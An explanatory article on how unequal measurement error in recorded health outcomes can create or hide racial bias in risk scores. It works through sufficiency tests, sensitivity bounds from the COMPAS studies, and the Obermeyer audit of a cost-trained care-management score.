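# Measurement error in outcome labels and racial bias in health risk scores

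## Health risk scores, outcome labels and the sufficiency test

A health risk score is a number that a doctor, hospital or insurer computes from a patient's records to predict a future outcome and help decide who gets a service. Developers build these scores by fitting a statistical model to records of what happened to earlier patients, such as diagnoses, hospital stays and bills. These records miss much illness, and they often miss more of it in some racial groups than in others. A score fitted to them can therefore rank two equally sick people differently depending on their race. Checking a score for racial bias is difficult for the same reason, because there is usually little to check it against except more records.

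### Who uses the scores

British general practitioners use QRISK3 to estimate a patient's chance of a heart attack or stroke over the next ten years, and doctors in many countries use FRAX to estimate the chance of a fracture. The review *Critical appraisal of fairness metrics for artificial intelligence-based clinical prediction models* names these two as exceptions in a field that has so far had little effect on care. It also distinguishes prognostic models, which estimate the chance of an outcome over a set period, from diagnostic models, which estimate the chance that a person has a condition now.

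LACE and HOSPITAL, two of the best-studied hospital risk scores, predict whether a patient will be readmitted within 30 days of discharge, and a hospital can use them to decide who gets closer follow-up at home. Wang, Landers and colleagues (2022), in *A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models and its pilot application*, point out that both scores predict the use of care rather than the need for it. Insurance, the local hospital's resources and a patient's willingness to seek help all affect use.

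In 2024, 71% of non-federal acute care hospitals in the United States used predictive models within their electronic health record system, up from 66% in 2023, according to *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024* (Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues, 2025). Hospitals most often used the models to predict inpatients' health trajectories or risks, and next most often to identify high-risk outpatients for follow-up. Of the hospitals with such models, 74% reported evaluating at least some of them for bias.

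### Fitting a model to a record

A developer takes a large set of past patients and picks a date for each one. Everything in the record before that date (age, diagnoses, prescriptions, visits) becomes the input. The developer then checks whether the outcome was recorded within some period after that date, perhaps one year or five. A computer searches a family of formulas for the one with the smallest average loss, where loss is a penalty for the distance between the prediction and the recorded outcome. Squared loss, for example, is (prediction − outcome)². No formula has a lower average squared loss than one that predicts, for each person, the average recorded outcome among people with the same inputs.

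Suppose 100 past patients had identical records, and 12 of them were diagnosed with diabetes within five years. The best score for the next such patient is 12%. Now suppose another 6 of the 100 developed diabetes but were not diagnosed. The best score is still 12%, because nothing in the data distinguishes those 6 from the healthy patients. A larger dataset or a better formula would bring the score closer to 12%, not to the true rate of 18%.

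Once the model is in use, staff usually set a cut-off and offer the service to everyone above it.

### One patient, three outcomes

A hypothetical 52-year-old bus driver has slowly rising blood sugar. Her clinic runs a diabetes prevention course and wants to give the places to the patients most likely to develop the disease within five years. She develops it in the third year, but she blames her tiredness on her shifts and doesn't see a doctor about it until the seventh.

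The *target outcome* is what the decision-maker wants to know, here whether the patient will develop diabetes within five years. The true answer is yes. The *training label* is the recorded outcome that the developer fits the model to predict. If that outcome is a diabetes code within five years, her label is no, because her record has no such code. The *audit outcome* is the recorded outcome that someone uses to check the finished score across groups. If a research team tests every patient's blood at the five-year mark and finds her value in the diabetic range, her audit outcome is yes. If the team used diagnosis codes instead, her audit outcome would wrongly be no, like her training label.

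The code and the blood test are both *proxy outcomes*, meaning recorded outcomes that stand in for the target outcome in training or in an audit. The blood test is the better proxy, but Jeong, Anand and colleagues note in *The Label Is Not the Disease* (2026) that one value beyond a diagnostic threshold shows an abnormality at one moment, while a diagnosis also requires confirmation and clinical judgment. Other targets, such as "need for care", have no blood test and are not observed directly, so the developers of a widely used care-management score trained it on cost.

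### Three kinds of error

Measurement error is the difference between the recorded outcome and the true one, and what it does to a score depends on its pattern.

*Random error* has no consistent direction. If a nurse takes a patient's blood pressure many times, the readings will vary, but their average will be close to the true value. *Systematic error* shifts measurements in one direction. A gauge that rests at 4 instead of 0 adds 4 to every reading, and repeating the measurement doesn't remove the error. *Differential measurement error* is error that differs between groups among people with the same true outcome. A cuff that is too small for the arm reads high, so a clinic with only one standard cuff will overstate the blood pressure of patients with large arms and get everyone else's about right.

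The words "with the same true outcome" are essential to the definition. If diabetes really is more common in one group, that group's records should show more of it, so a difference in recorded rates is not evidence of error. Let T be the target outcome, Y a recorded outcome and A the patient's group. There is no differential error when Y is independent of A given T, meaning that among patients with the same true outcome, the distribution of recorded outcomes is the same in every group. *A Causal Perspective On Label Bias* (Mhasawade, D'Amour and Pfohl, 2024) uses this condition to define an unbiased proxy when the recorded outcome is a consequence of the true one.

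Because of missed diagnoses, health data record many sick people as healthy but few healthy people as sick. *Ground(less) Truth* (2023), which sorts the error models that researchers commonly assume, classifies this as class-dependent error and notes that a model trained on such labels gives biased estimates of the target outcome. If the data misrecorded sick and healthy people at equal rates, a modeller could still recover an unbiased estimate. A score can therefore be too low for everyone even when doctors miss the same share of cases in every group. When they miss a larger share in one group, the score can be even lower for that group. *Hierarchical Bayesian Models to Mitigate Systematic Disparities in Prediction with Proxy Outcomes* (2024) uses a diabetes example to show that if the error in the proxy is correlated with a predictor, errors in the prediction can be too, and decisions based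 on that prediction can leave some communities under-served. Error in a model's predictions of the target outcome that comes from systematic error in its training label is usually called *label bias*.

### How records come to understate illness in one group

Several people have to handle a case of disease before it becomes a code in a database, and a group's cases can go unrecorded at any step.

Error in outcome labels starts with access to care, because records cover only the people who reach it. *From coding to conclusions*, a guide for researchers who use British primary care data, makes this point and cites the "inverse care law", the observation that medical care is hardest to get where people need it most. Some groups may seek or receive less care even when they are comparably insured, and *Assessing ascertainment bias in atrial fibrillation across US minority groups* includes language,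 cultural barriers and discrimination among the reasons. *Inherent Bias in Electronic Health Records* adds that some people choose to stay out of the data because they distrust the health system.

Diagnoses can also be missed at the referral stage. *Ethnic inequalities in multiple long-term health conditions in the United Kingdom* reports that people from minority ethnic groups in Britain have broadly equitable access to primary care but are less likely to reach some specialist services. Conditions that only a specialist can confirm will then be under-recorded in these groups.

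Someone then has to order a test, and doctors more often test patients they already consider high-risk. In *Correcting heterogeneous diagnostic bias when developing clinical prediction models*, Benitez-Aurioles, Silva and colleagues (2026) observe that sex, ethnicity and socioeconomic status may also affect how often a patient gets tested. An untested patient normally enters the training data as a negative, just like a patient who tested negative. If the disease worsens over time, doctors may eventually diagnose it when the symptoms become too severe to overlook, but a five-year label window may have closed by then. The late diagnosis code also makes a long-standing disease look like a new case.

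Diagnosis is a separate step from testing. Jeong and colleagues distinguish a test result in the disease range, a clinician's awareness of the condition, and a code or prescription in the record, and a patient can have the first without the other two. Clinicians sometimes misread symptoms, and may do so more often for some groups, but a doctor can also reasonably decide that a borderline result does not call for a diagnosis. A missing code is therefore weak evidence of a mistake.

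The last source of label error is coding. *A narrative review on the validity of electronic health record-based research* recounts that electronic records developed largely around billing, scheduling and clinical record-keeping. Researchers often use the billing codes to identify illness. What gets recorded depends on local habits and financial incentives, according to *Why do probabilistic clinical models fail to transport between sites*, so a group that gets most of its care at a few hospitals that code sparsely may look healthier in its records than it is. *From coding to conclusions* describes how stigma can also affect what a patient says, what the doctor hears and what goes into the notes, which the patient may now be able to read online.

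These routes do not all bias the data in the same direction. If doctors think a group is prone to a disease, they may test its members more, and the group's records may then be more complete than everyone else's. Researchers have to establish separately for each disease and dataset which group's illness the data understate, and by how much.

### Sufficiency, calibration and separation

Auditors need a rule for deciding whether a score treats groups alike. Write R for the score. A score satisfies *sufficiency* when Y is independent of A given R: people with the same score have the same distribution of outcomes, whatever their group. For a yes-or-no outcome and two groups a and b, this means that at every score r

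P(Y = 1 | R = r, A = a) = P(Y = 1 | R = r, A = b).

Many papers use a weaker form that compares only averages, E[Y | R, A] = E[Y | R]. The two forms are equivalent for yes-or-no outcomes but not for quantities such as spending. Two groups with the same score could have equal average bills even if one group has far more patients with very high bills.

*Calibration by group* requires that, within each group, the average outcome at a given score equal that score: E[Y | R = r, A = a] = r. This is a stricter condition than equal averages. The table shows three invented results for patients with a score of 20%.

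| Outcome rate in group a | Outcome rate in group b | Calibrated by group at this score? | Sufficient at this score? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 20% | Yes | Yes |
| 30% | 30% | No | Yes |
| 20% | 30% | No | No |

The fault in the middle row is fairly harmless, since relabeling the score from 20% to 30% would correct it for everyone. No relabeling that applies equally to all groups can correct the fault in the last row.

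A model trained without any fairness constraint tends to pass this test on its own training label. If group b's recorded outcomes were higher than group a's at the same score, and the inputs allowed the model to tell the groups apart, then raising group b's scores would reduce the loss. A well-fitted model has few such improvements left. Liu, Simchowitz and Hardt (2018) derived a bound from this reasoning in *The implicit fairness criterion of unconstrained learning*. Their sufficiency gap is the average absolute difference between the expected outcome given the score alone and the expected outcome given both score and group. With squared loss, the gap cannot exceed four times the square root of the score's excess loss, measured against the best possible score based on both the inputs and the group. An excess loss of 0.0001 thus allows a gap of at most 4 percentage points. The guarantee weakens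 when group membership matters for the outcome and the inputs do not reveal it. Passing the test also does not prove that a score is useful, because a score that gave every patient their group's average outcome would satisfy sufficiency and calibration perfectly.

*Separation* reverses the condition and requires that people with the same outcome have the same distribution of scores whatever their group (R independent of A given Y). False positive and false negative rates are then each the same across groups at any cut-off. When an outcome is more common in one group than in another, even a score that predicts as well as possible for each group will generally fail this test. Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025) use this point in *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* to argue against audits that treat unequal error rates as proof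 of unfairness.

Scores that allocate help usually use a single cut-off. If sufficiency holds, patients at that cut-off have the same expected outcome in every group. If it fails, the groups face what Mhasawade and colleagues call different implicit thresholds, so members of one group have to be sicker than members of the other to qualify for the same service. This reasoning depends on the assumption that people at higher risk gain more from the service, which is not true of every service.

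Each of these formulas contains an outcome, Y, that somebody has to choose. The clinic's score might be sufficient for diabetes codes but not for diabetes itself, if patients with equal scores are diagnosed at equal rates while one group has more undiagnosed disease. *Fair inference on error-prone outcomes* (2020) warns that switching to a better proxy does not necessarily solve the problem, since a score without racial bias on the new proxy may still show it on others that capture different aspects of health. Pfohl and colleagues stress that such errors cannot be detected in the observed data without some knowledge of how the bias arose. Any claim that a health risk score is fair or biased should therefore specify the outcome for which sufficiency is being judged. An auditor who proposes a second outcome then has to give a reason for believing that it misses no more illness in one group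 than in another.

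## How unequal error creates a false gap or hides a real one

An auditor checking whether patients with equal scores are equally ill can usually compare only their recorded illness. Common fairness measures, including calibration, treat the labels in the evaluation data as true. *Fairness On The Ground* (2021) makes this point and adds that fairness papers often admit that labels might be biased but rarely measure the bias.

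### The gap identity

As before, T is the target outcome, Y the recorded outcome, R the score and A the group. T and Y have to be in the same units, for example both yes-or-no outcomes coded as 1 and 0, or both amounts in dollars. Each person's recorded outcome then equals the true outcome plus an error, Y − T. The same holds for averages, so among people in group a with score r

E[Y | R = r, A = a] = E[T | R = r, A = a] + E[Y − T | R = r, A = a].

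Write the same line for group b and subtract. If Δ stands for group b's average minus group a's average at that score, then

Δ(recorded outcome) = Δ(true outcome) + Δ(error).

This is arithmetic and needs no assumption about how the error arose. Elzayn and Goldin (2026), in *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness*, measure miscalibration between groups as the gap in average outcome at a given score. They prefer measuring the gap's size to a pass-or-fail test because a large gap is worse than a small one, and the measure works for spending as well as for yes-or-no outcomes.

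If the score is sufficient for the true outcome, the true gap is zero, but the auditor sees a spurious gap equal to the difference in average error between the groups. If the score is instead sufficient for the recorded outcome, the auditor sees no gap. When the average errors differ, however, there is a true gap of the same size in the opposite direction, and the records hide this violation of sufficiency.

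The error term in this identity is the difference between the groups' average errors among people with the same score, while differential measurement error is a difference among people with the same true outcome. If doctors miss 40% of cases in both groups, and the true risks at some score are 20% and 30%, the recorded risks will be 12% and 18%. The average errors are −8 and −12 percentage points despite the equal miss rate, and the gap shrinks from 10 points to 6. For a yes-or-no outcome, equal error rates can shrink a gap, but they can't create one where the true risks are equal, and they can't hide one completely unless the record is useless as a measure of the disease.

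### Missed diagnoses, worked through

A yes-or-no outcome is simple to analyze if no healthy person has a diagnosis on record and a sick person's chance of having one depends on their group but not their score. Within each group, recorded risk is then the true risk multiplied by the share of cases that doctors record.

Suppose doctors at the clinic with the diabetes prevention course record 90% of true cases in group a and 60% in group b. The table shows the result at one value of the score.

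| | True risk, group a | True risk, group b | Recorded risk, group a | Recorded risk, group b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score sufficient for diabetes | 30% | 30% | 27% | 18% |
| Score sufficient for diabetes codes | 20% | 30% | 18% | 18% |

In the top row, an auditor with only the codes would see fewer diagnoses in group b and conclude that the score exaggerates that group's risk. Lowering group b's scores to match would take course places away from patients who are just as likely to develop diabetes as those in group a. In the bottom row, the auditor would find no gap, but if the clinic sets its cut-off at this score, it admits members of group a at a true risk of 20% and members of group b only at 30%.

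The hidden gap, in percentage points, also grows with the score. When a score is sufficient for the codes, the true risk in group b is 90/60 = 1.5 times the true risk in group a. At a recorded risk of 6%, the true risks are 6.7% in group a and 10% in group b, and at 36% they are 40% and 60%. Programs select patients from the top of the range, where the gap is largest.

No score can be sufficient for both outcomes here, except where the true risk is zero, because equal true risks multiplied by 0.9 and 0.6 give unequal recorded risks. *On Group Sufficiency Under Label Bias* (Zhang, Salaudeen and Ghassemi, 2025) proves more generally that a developer who enforces sufficiency on labels with this kind of bias necessarily produces a score that is miscalibrated between groups on the true labels. The paper also proposes a training penalty that reduced the sufficiency gap by up to 7.2% in experiments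 on eight datasets.

Ordinary training tends to produce the bottom row even if nobody enforces sufficiency. In experiments by Liu and colleagues, the sufficiency gap shrank as they added training examples and grew when they removed inputs or strengthened regularization, a penalty that keeps a model simple. The usual ways of improving a model therefore bring it closer to passing an audit that uses the biased label.

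The assumption that recording doesn't depend on the score is doubtful in medicine. High-risk patients get more tests, so the share of cases that are recorded probably rises with the score, and it may rise faster in one group. The gap identity still holds at each score, but the gap may change size or even direction from one score to another. An audit that reports one overall number can miss this. Elzayn and Goldin's summary measure gives most weight to common scores at which both groups are well represented, and gaps in opposite directions offset each other, so the measure can be zero even when there is a gap at every score.

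### When an optimal score passes the test

A score can also fail the test even when every outcome in the data is correct. Pfohl and colleagues studied optimal models, which predict exactly the average outcome for each combination of inputs, under several assumptions about how two groups differ.

If group membership is one of the inputs, an optimal model satisfies sufficiency in all of the settings they considered in which no people are missing. If it isn't, the causal structure guarantees sufficiency only when people with the same inputs have the same risk in both groups. For example, a disease might be more common in group b but cause the same symptoms in everyone. A patient from group b is then more likely to have the disease than a patient from group a with the same symptoms. A score that uses only the symptoms will give both patients the same number, so it will not satisfy sufficiency.

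The researchers saw the same effect in California census data. A model that predicted enrollment in public health insurance without using race or ethnicity violated sufficiency for nearly every racial and ethnic group, although the miscalibration looked minor. A gap in an audit may therefore come from information missing from the inputs.

Missing people can also bias a score. Pfohl and colleagues use the term selection bias for data that do not represent the population in which the score will be used. Its effect depends on what determines who gets into the data. If inclusion depends only on the inputs or on group, an optimal model that uses both will also satisfy sufficiency in the full population. If inclusion depends only on the outcome, the score will be badly calibrated but still sufficient, because it will be wrong by the same amount for everyone with the same true risk. In one of their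 simulations, 80% of the people with the outcome entered the training data but only 40% of those without it. By Bayes' rule, a true risk of 30% then looks like 46%, whichever group the person belongs to.

The test fails when a person's chance of being in the data depends on both outcome and group. Another simulation kept 80% of the people without the outcome in both groups, but kept 50% of those with the outcome in one group and 25% in the other. A score of 21% then corresponds to a true risk of 30% in the first group and 46% in the second. An audit on the same data would find no gap, because the people who would have revealed it are missing. Hospital data could be skewed this way if sick people in one group are more likely to stay away.

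### Two explanations for the same records

Suppose an audit finds that, among patients with the same score, 27% of group a and 18% of group b have a diabetes code. One explanation is that both groups have a true risk of 30%, but doctors record 90% of cases in group a and only 60% in group b. In that case, the score is fair and the gap comes from errors in the label. If doctors instead record every case, the true risks are 27% and 18%, and the score treats unequal risks as equal.

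Both explanations imply the same joint distribution of score, group and recorded outcome. Every statistic an auditor could calculate from these is therefore the same under both, including calibration curves, error rates and significance tests. Data on another million patients would only make the estimates of 27% and 18% more precise. Many intermediate explanations, with different recording rates, fit equally well.

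More detailed inputs don't generally remove the ambiguity, because a lower recorded rate for any type of patient could still reflect either a lower true risk or a lower recording rate. High accuracy on the recorded outcome doesn't remove it either. *Risk Scores, Label Bias, and Everything but the Kitchen Sink* (2023) notes that a model may predict a proxy outcome well without predicting the true outcome accurately if the error in the proxy isn't random.

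Recorded data can sometimes rule out a combination of assumptions. Suppose people with the same inputs have the same true risk in both groups, and the recording error depends only on group and true outcome. *How to be fair?* (2024), a study of label and selection bias, proves that the two groups' recorded risks must then be linearly related. If there are no false positives, the line passes through zero. In the clinic example, recorded risk in group b would be two-thirds of recorded risk in group a for every type of patient. If it were two-thirds among smokers and nine-tenths among non-smokers, at least one of the assumptions must be wrong, but we could not tell which from the recorded data.

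Knowledge from outside the records can help correct for unequal error. The diabetes model in *Hierarchical Bayesian Models to Mitigate Systematic Disparities in Prediction with Proxy Outcomes* assumes that uninsured people's disease must be more severe before it is diagnosed, and it uses public health research on diabetes prevalence to adjust for the difference. The patient data alone could not determine all of the model's parameters. Where outside knowledge is limited, the paper recommends trying a range of values and checking how much the predictions change.

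Roy, Girmachew and Chavan (July 2026), in *KAISEN*, built an automated audit procedure to separate the two explanations and tested it on simulated patients with 16 diseases. They had created the disparities, so they knew the correct explanation in every case. In one setting, the model relied too heavily on misleading inputs for a disadvantaged group. In another, about 40% of the labels for uninsured patients were wrong, compared with 4% for other patients.

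The procedure used two measurements to tell a model problem from a label problem:

- It replaced certain inputs of the disadvantaged group with typical values from a reference group and measured how far the predictions moved.
- It measured how far predictions and recorded outcomes disagreed in the group, compared with everyone else.

It compared both results with those from a matched set of patients without any disparity, then reported a model problem, label noise or no material disparity. It was right in all 144 cases in the controlled tests.

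Roy and colleagues then gave the procedure the wrong input columns to alter, which they call a "misspecified proxy". ("Proxy" here means an input that is correlated with group, not a proxy outcome.) All 48 runs contained a model problem, but the procedure never identified it, returning "no material disparity" in 36 runs and "label noise" in 12. Its output contained no warning that anything had gone wrong. The 12 verdicts of label noise would have led an investigator to check the data when the fault was in the model. In another 48 runs, the researchers introduced both a model problem and label noise, and the procedure diagnosed the model problem in 21 runs and the label noise in 27.

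The perfect score in the controlled tests is weak evidence of performance in real hospitals, which have no matched set of patients known to be free of disparity. The simulation also flipped labels in both directions, whereas missed diagnoses produce errors in only one. The disagreement measure can miss one-directional error entirely. Suppose a model predicts 27% for some patients in group a and 18% for equally sick patients in group b, matching the recorded rates. The average distance between prediction and record is then 39 percentage points in group a and 30 in group b. Group b would appear to have the better labels even though it has more missed diagnoses.

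### How much error would overturn a finding

If the amount of error is unknown, an auditor can calculate how much error would reverse the result. *Fairness Evaluation in Presence of Biased Noisy Labels* (Fogliato, G'Sell and Chouldechova, 2020) does this for scores that courts use to predict whether a defendant will reoffend. Developers train and check these scores on new arrests, but many offenses never lead to an arrest, and police may detect a larger share in one racial group than in another. Undetected offenses create the same kind of error in arrest data that undiagnosed illnesses create in health data.

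Fogliato and colleagues' main example was COMPAS, a commercial risk score. In 2016 the news organization ProPublica reported that COMPAS wrongly labeled black defendants as high-risk more often than white defendants. Critics of the report replied that the score was calibrated, because defendants with the same score had similar rearrest rates regardless of race. Fogliato and colleagues asked whether the score would still be calibrated to actual reoffending if some white defendants had reoffended without being arrested. To keep the calculation simple, they assumed that there were no false arrests and that the records for black defendants were complete. They called these assumptions implausible and showed in a supplement how to relax them.

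The defense was fragile. If the hidden reoffenders amounted to 4% of white defendants, COMPAS could fail the calibration test, depending on which scores those people had. At 7%, it failed whatever their scores were. A separate test that compared rearrest rates at each of the ten score levels was even more sensitive. COMPAS failed it with only 20 hidden reoffenders if all of them had a score of 8. If no more than a tenth of the true reoffenders at any level could be hidden, 30 were needed.

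They also showed how a gap could be spurious. A score they built from Pennsylvania sentencing data appeared to overestimate the risk of white offenders. The gap would disappear if police had caught every black reoffender but missed 1,001 white reoffenders, which is 6.9% of all white reoffenders in the data, caught or not. If police had missed many more, the score could underestimate the risk of white offenders.

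Measures of accuracy were also uncertain. The AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen reoffender has a higher score than a randomly chosen non-reoffender. It was about 0.69 for white defendants in the COMPAS data. If 5% of these defendants were hidden reoffenders, the true AUC could be anywhere from 0.63 to 0.76. If 12% were, it could be anywhere from 0.51, which is barely better than chance, to 0.84.

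These ranges are wide because they include the extreme cases in which the hidden reoffenders all have the highest scores or all have the lowest. Such cases are unlikely, but the recorded data can't exclude them. The analysis therefore shows how much error would overturn a finding, but other data are needed to tell whether that much error exists. Fogliato and colleagues suggest studies of self-reported offending as one source. For a disease, the equivalent would be a survey that tests a random sample of people, whether or not they have seen a doctor.

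Fawkes, Andrews and colleagues (2024), in *The Fragility of Fairness*, reproduced the COMPAS bounds with a general method and then varied the assumptions. The bounds narrowed considerably when the researchers assumed that the chance of recording a true case depended only on group. Each group's recorded cases are then a random sample of its true cases, so both have the same false negative rate (the share of true cases that a score classifies as low-risk). That rate can therefore be calculated exactly. The researchers caution that an unrealistic assumption of this kind gives a false sense of security, and they advise analysts to start with as few assumptions as possible.

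They also ran the method on 14 common fairness datasets. In the worst case, small amounts of label error were often enough to make a fairness check uninformative. Demographic parity, which requires a model to flag the same share of each group and ignores the outcome, was the most robust measure. Predictive parity was the most fragile. It requires that the people a model flags have the same outcome rate in every group, which makes it a coarser version of sufficiency. An auditor who chooses sufficiency because it matches the decision therefore relies heavily on good labels.

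### What a second outcome can prove

Another approach is to use an outcome that is recorded more accurately. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (Corbett-Davies and Goel, 2018) describes this as common practice in criminal justice. Because police arrest black and white people at different rates for the same minor offenses, developers often train scores on arrests for violent crime, where they believe the error is smaller. An auditor can do something similar without retraining the score by comparing groups on a second recorded outcome, Z.

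The argument for doing so needs one assumption: Z is independent of group given the true outcome and the score. Among people who have the same score and are equally sick, Z must have the same distribution in both groups. Now write the distribution of Z at a given score as an average over the possible true outcomes t:

P(Z = z | R = r, A = a) = Σₜ P(Z = z | T = t, R = r, A = a) × P(T = t | R = r, A = a).

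The factor that contains Z doesn't depend on group, by assumption. If the score is sufficient for T, the factor P(T = t | R = r, A = a) doesn't depend on group either. The sum is then the same for both groups, so the score is also sufficient for Z. Therefore, if the groups differ on Z at the same score, the score is not sufficient for the true outcome T.

This proof works even if Z is inaccurate or in different units from T, as long as Z is equally inaccurate for both groups. Its errors can depend on the score, for example because doctors test high scorers more often, as long as doctors do this equally in both groups.

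However, an auditor who finds a gap in Z has shown only that either the score or the assumption is wrong. The assumption can also fail because of how T is defined. Suppose T is whether a person has diabetes, and at the same score, the cases in group b are more advanced than those in group a. A test that detects advanced disease more easily will find more diabetes in group b even if the disease is equally common in both groups. Z then depends on group among people with the same T and the same score, which violates the assumption.

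### Why the absence of a gap proves less

The proof does not work in reverse. A label assigned by coin flip is independent of group whatever else we condition on, so it will never show a gap, however unfair the score is.

Real outcomes are better than coin flips, but they still blur differences. Sensitivity is the share of true cases that a test detects, and specificity is the share of non-cases that it correctly clears. If both are the same in the two groups at a given score, the rate of positive results there is

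(1 − specificity) + (sensitivity + specificity − 1) × true risk.

If Z has 80% sensitivity and 95% specificity in both groups, a group with a true risk of 20% has a measured rate of 0.05 + 0.75 × 0.20 = 20%, and a group with a true risk of 30% has a measured rate of 0.05 + 0.75 × 0.30 = 27.5%. The measured gap is therefore 7.5 points instead of 10. The lower-risk group's rate happens to be correct because missed cases and false positives each equal 4% of that group and cancel out.

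With a sensitivity of only 30%, the same true risks would give 10% and 12.5%. If 500 people from each group had this score, the standard error of the difference would be about 2 points, so an auditor could easily attribute the 2.5-point gap to chance. Similarly, in simulations by Roy and colleagues, error rates differed between age groups by an average of 11 percentage points, but the gap was not statistically significant for any of the 16 diseases. The smallest age group contained so few cases that the audit could reliably detect only gaps of about 33 points or more.

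In this yes-or-no case with equal error rates, a gap of exactly zero in a very large sample would confirm sufficiency, provided that sensitivity and specificity don't add up to exactly 1. This fails when the target outcome has more than two levels. Suppose that, at the same score, 20% of group a have mild disease and 10% have severe disease, while 10% of group b have mild disease and 20% have severe disease. A test that detects 80% of both mild and severe cases, with no false positives, will be positive for 24% of each group. Group b is sicker, but the test results show no gap. "Need for care" has many levels, so this objection applies to most scores that allocate help.

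### When the direction of the error is known

An outcome Z with unequal error can still be useful if the auditor knows which group's illness it understates. By the gap identity, the true gap equals the gap in Z minus the gap in Z's error, so the gap in Z is an upper bound on the true gap when the error gap is positive and a lower bound when it is negative.

Suppose Z detects 80% of cases in group a and 70% in group b, without false positives. At the same score, true risks of 20% in group a and 30% in group b then appear as 16% and 21%. The auditor doesn't know the detection rates but has good reason to think that Z misses at least as large a share of cases in group b as in group a. Under-detection can't explain group b's higher rate of Z, because it would lower that rate. The true gap must therefore be at least the 5 points that the auditor sees, and here it is 10. The argument also works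 with false positives, provided that they are no more common in group b than in group a and that Z is more often positive in sick people than in healthy ones.

The same Z is much less helpful if group b shows an equal or lower rate, because group b might be healthier, equally sick, or sicker with the extra cases missed. If Z instead overstates illness in group b, perhaps because doctors test its members more often, a higher rate doesn't prove that group b is sicker, but an equal or lower rate would be evidence that it is no sicker than group a at that score.

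## The care-management score checked against cost and against illness

The best-known audit of a health risk score against a second outcome examined a commercial score that helps American hospitals choose patients for extra care. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) compared Black and White patients who had the same score. The two groups' medical bills over the following year were nearly equal, but the Black patients were considerably sicker.

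### The program and its score

Many health systems run "high-risk care management" programs for patients with complex medical needs. Enrolled patients get dedicated nurses, extra primary care appointments and help coordinating their treatment. The programs are expensive and places are limited, so health systems use scores to decide whom to enroll. By industry estimates, health systems and insurers apply such scores to about 200 million people in the United States each year.

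Outside researchers can rarely examine a commercial score closely, because manufacturers keep the details secret. Obermeyer and colleagues worked with a large academic hospital that used one, so they had the scores, the inputs, the training label and the patients' later outcomes. They had no contact with the manufacturer until they finished their analysis.

The hospital automatically identified patients above the 97th percentile of the score for its program. For patients above the 55th percentile, it sent background information to their primary care doctors and asked the doctors to consider enrolling them. The score alone therefore did not determine who enrolled, but doctors' choices changed the racial mix only slightly.

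The sample included 6,079 Black and 43,539 White primary care patients from 2013 to 2015, whose insurance contracts made the hospital share the financial risk of their care. They were observed over 100,009 patient-years (each is one patient's data for one calendar year). Patients reported their own race in the hospital records. Anyone who identified as Black counted as Black, while only those who reported no other race or ethnicity counted as White. Commercial plans covered 71.2% of the sample, and Medicare, the federal program that mainly covers people over 65, covered 28.8%. The average age was 50.9, and 63% were women.

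The score's inputs came from the previous year's insurance claims. They included age, sex, type of insurance, diagnoses, procedures, medications and detailed costs, but the manufacturer deliberately left out race. The training label was total medical spending in the following year, although the score's stated purpose was to find patients with complex health needs.

### Equal costs, unequal illness

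Obermeyer and colleagues tested the weaker form of sufficiency, which compares only averages, first for cost and then for health. They measured health mainly by the number of active chronic conditions, based on diagnoses in the hospital's electronic records.

| Outcome | Position in the score range | Black patients | White patients | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost in the following year | Median | $5,147 | $4,995 | 3% |
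| Cost in the following year | Top 5% | $35,541 | $34,059 | 4% |
| Active chronic conditions | 97th percentile | 4.8 | 3.8 | 26.3% |

An auditor who used only the training label would have approved this score. The case shows why Mullainathan and Obermeyer (2021), in *On the Inequity of Predicting A While Hoping for B*, describe bias from a mismeasured proxy as harder to detect than other kinds of algorithmic bias. Adding race to the inputs would not have helped much. Black patients cost only slightly more than White patients with the same score, so a model that used race might have raised their scores a little.

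Comparing selection rates would have been even more misleading. Black patients made up 11.9% of the sample but 17.7% of those scoring above the 97th percentile, so the score might have seemed to favor them.

The researchers also compared blood pressure and laboratory results, which reflect how severe a disease is and how well treatment controls it. At the same score, Black patients had systolic blood pressure 5.7 mmHg higher and HbA1c, a measure of average blood sugar over the previous few months, 0.6 percentage points higher. They also had higher creatinine, which indicates worse kidney function, and lower hematocrit, which indicates anemia. The researchers calculated that the gaps in blood pressure and HbA1c imply differences in death rates of 7.6% and 30%, respectively. They extrapolated these figures from clinical trials and long-term studies of other people rather than from deaths at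 the hospital.

The paper also reports that Black patients had higher LDL ("bad") cholesterol than White patients with the same score, but this is the weakest of the five comparisons. Across the whole sample, average LDL was 103.0 mg/dL for Black patients and 103.4 for White patients, and the two groups' average scores were also close.

### The spending wedge

Among patients with the same number of chronic conditions, Black patients generated $1,801 less in medical costs per year than White patients. Obermeyer and colleagues call this a wedge between needing care and receiving it. As a result, Black patients tend to be sicker than White patients with the same costs.

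Suppose that each condition adds $2,000 a year to a patient's costs, and that a Black patient costs $1,800 a year less than a White patient with the same number of conditions. A White patient with 4 conditions then costs as much as a Black patient with 4.9, so a model that predicts cost perfectly will give them the same score.

Black patients cost more overall than White patients, averaging $8,442 a year compared with $7,540, a difference of 12%. But they had 58% more active conditions (1.90 compared with 1.20), so the difference in cost was much smaller than the difference in illness would suggest.

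When the researchers controlled for patients' specific conditions instead of the number of conditions, the spending gap fell from $1,801 to $1,144. So a little over a third of the original gap arose because Black patients more often had conditions that are cheaper to treat. The remaining $1,144 is a difference in spending on patients with the same diagnoses.

The types of spending also differed. Black patients had lower costs for inpatient surgery and outpatient specialists, and higher costs for emergency visits and dialysis. In the whole sample, they averaged 0.35 emergency visits a year, compared with 0.19 for White patients, and 4.31 outpatient visits, compared with 4.94. We would expect this pattern if some Black patients were getting care only after a condition had become an emergency.

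Lack of insurance can't explain the gap in spending between equally sick Black and White patients, because everyone in the sample was insured. Obermeyer and colleagues point to problems with transportation, jobs and child care, which can keep poorer patients from using their insurance, and to the relationship between patients and doctors. They cite a trial that randomly assigned Black patients to a Black or a White doctor. Patients who saw a Black doctor took up significantly more of the recommended preventive care.

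The audit can't show how much each cause contributed, or how much of the spending gap is care that Black patients needed and didn't get rather than care that White patients got and didn't need. This hardly matters for the choice of label, since spending would be a poor measure of need in either case.

### The simulated swap

To estimate how many places in the program were at stake, the researchers simulated a selection without a gap in health between the groups. The procedure works as follows:

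1. Choose a threshold, such as the 97th percentile.
2. Take a White patient above the threshold and a Black patient below it.
3. If the Black patient has more chronic conditions, give that patient the White patient's place.
4. Repeat until the Black and White patients at the margin are equally sick.

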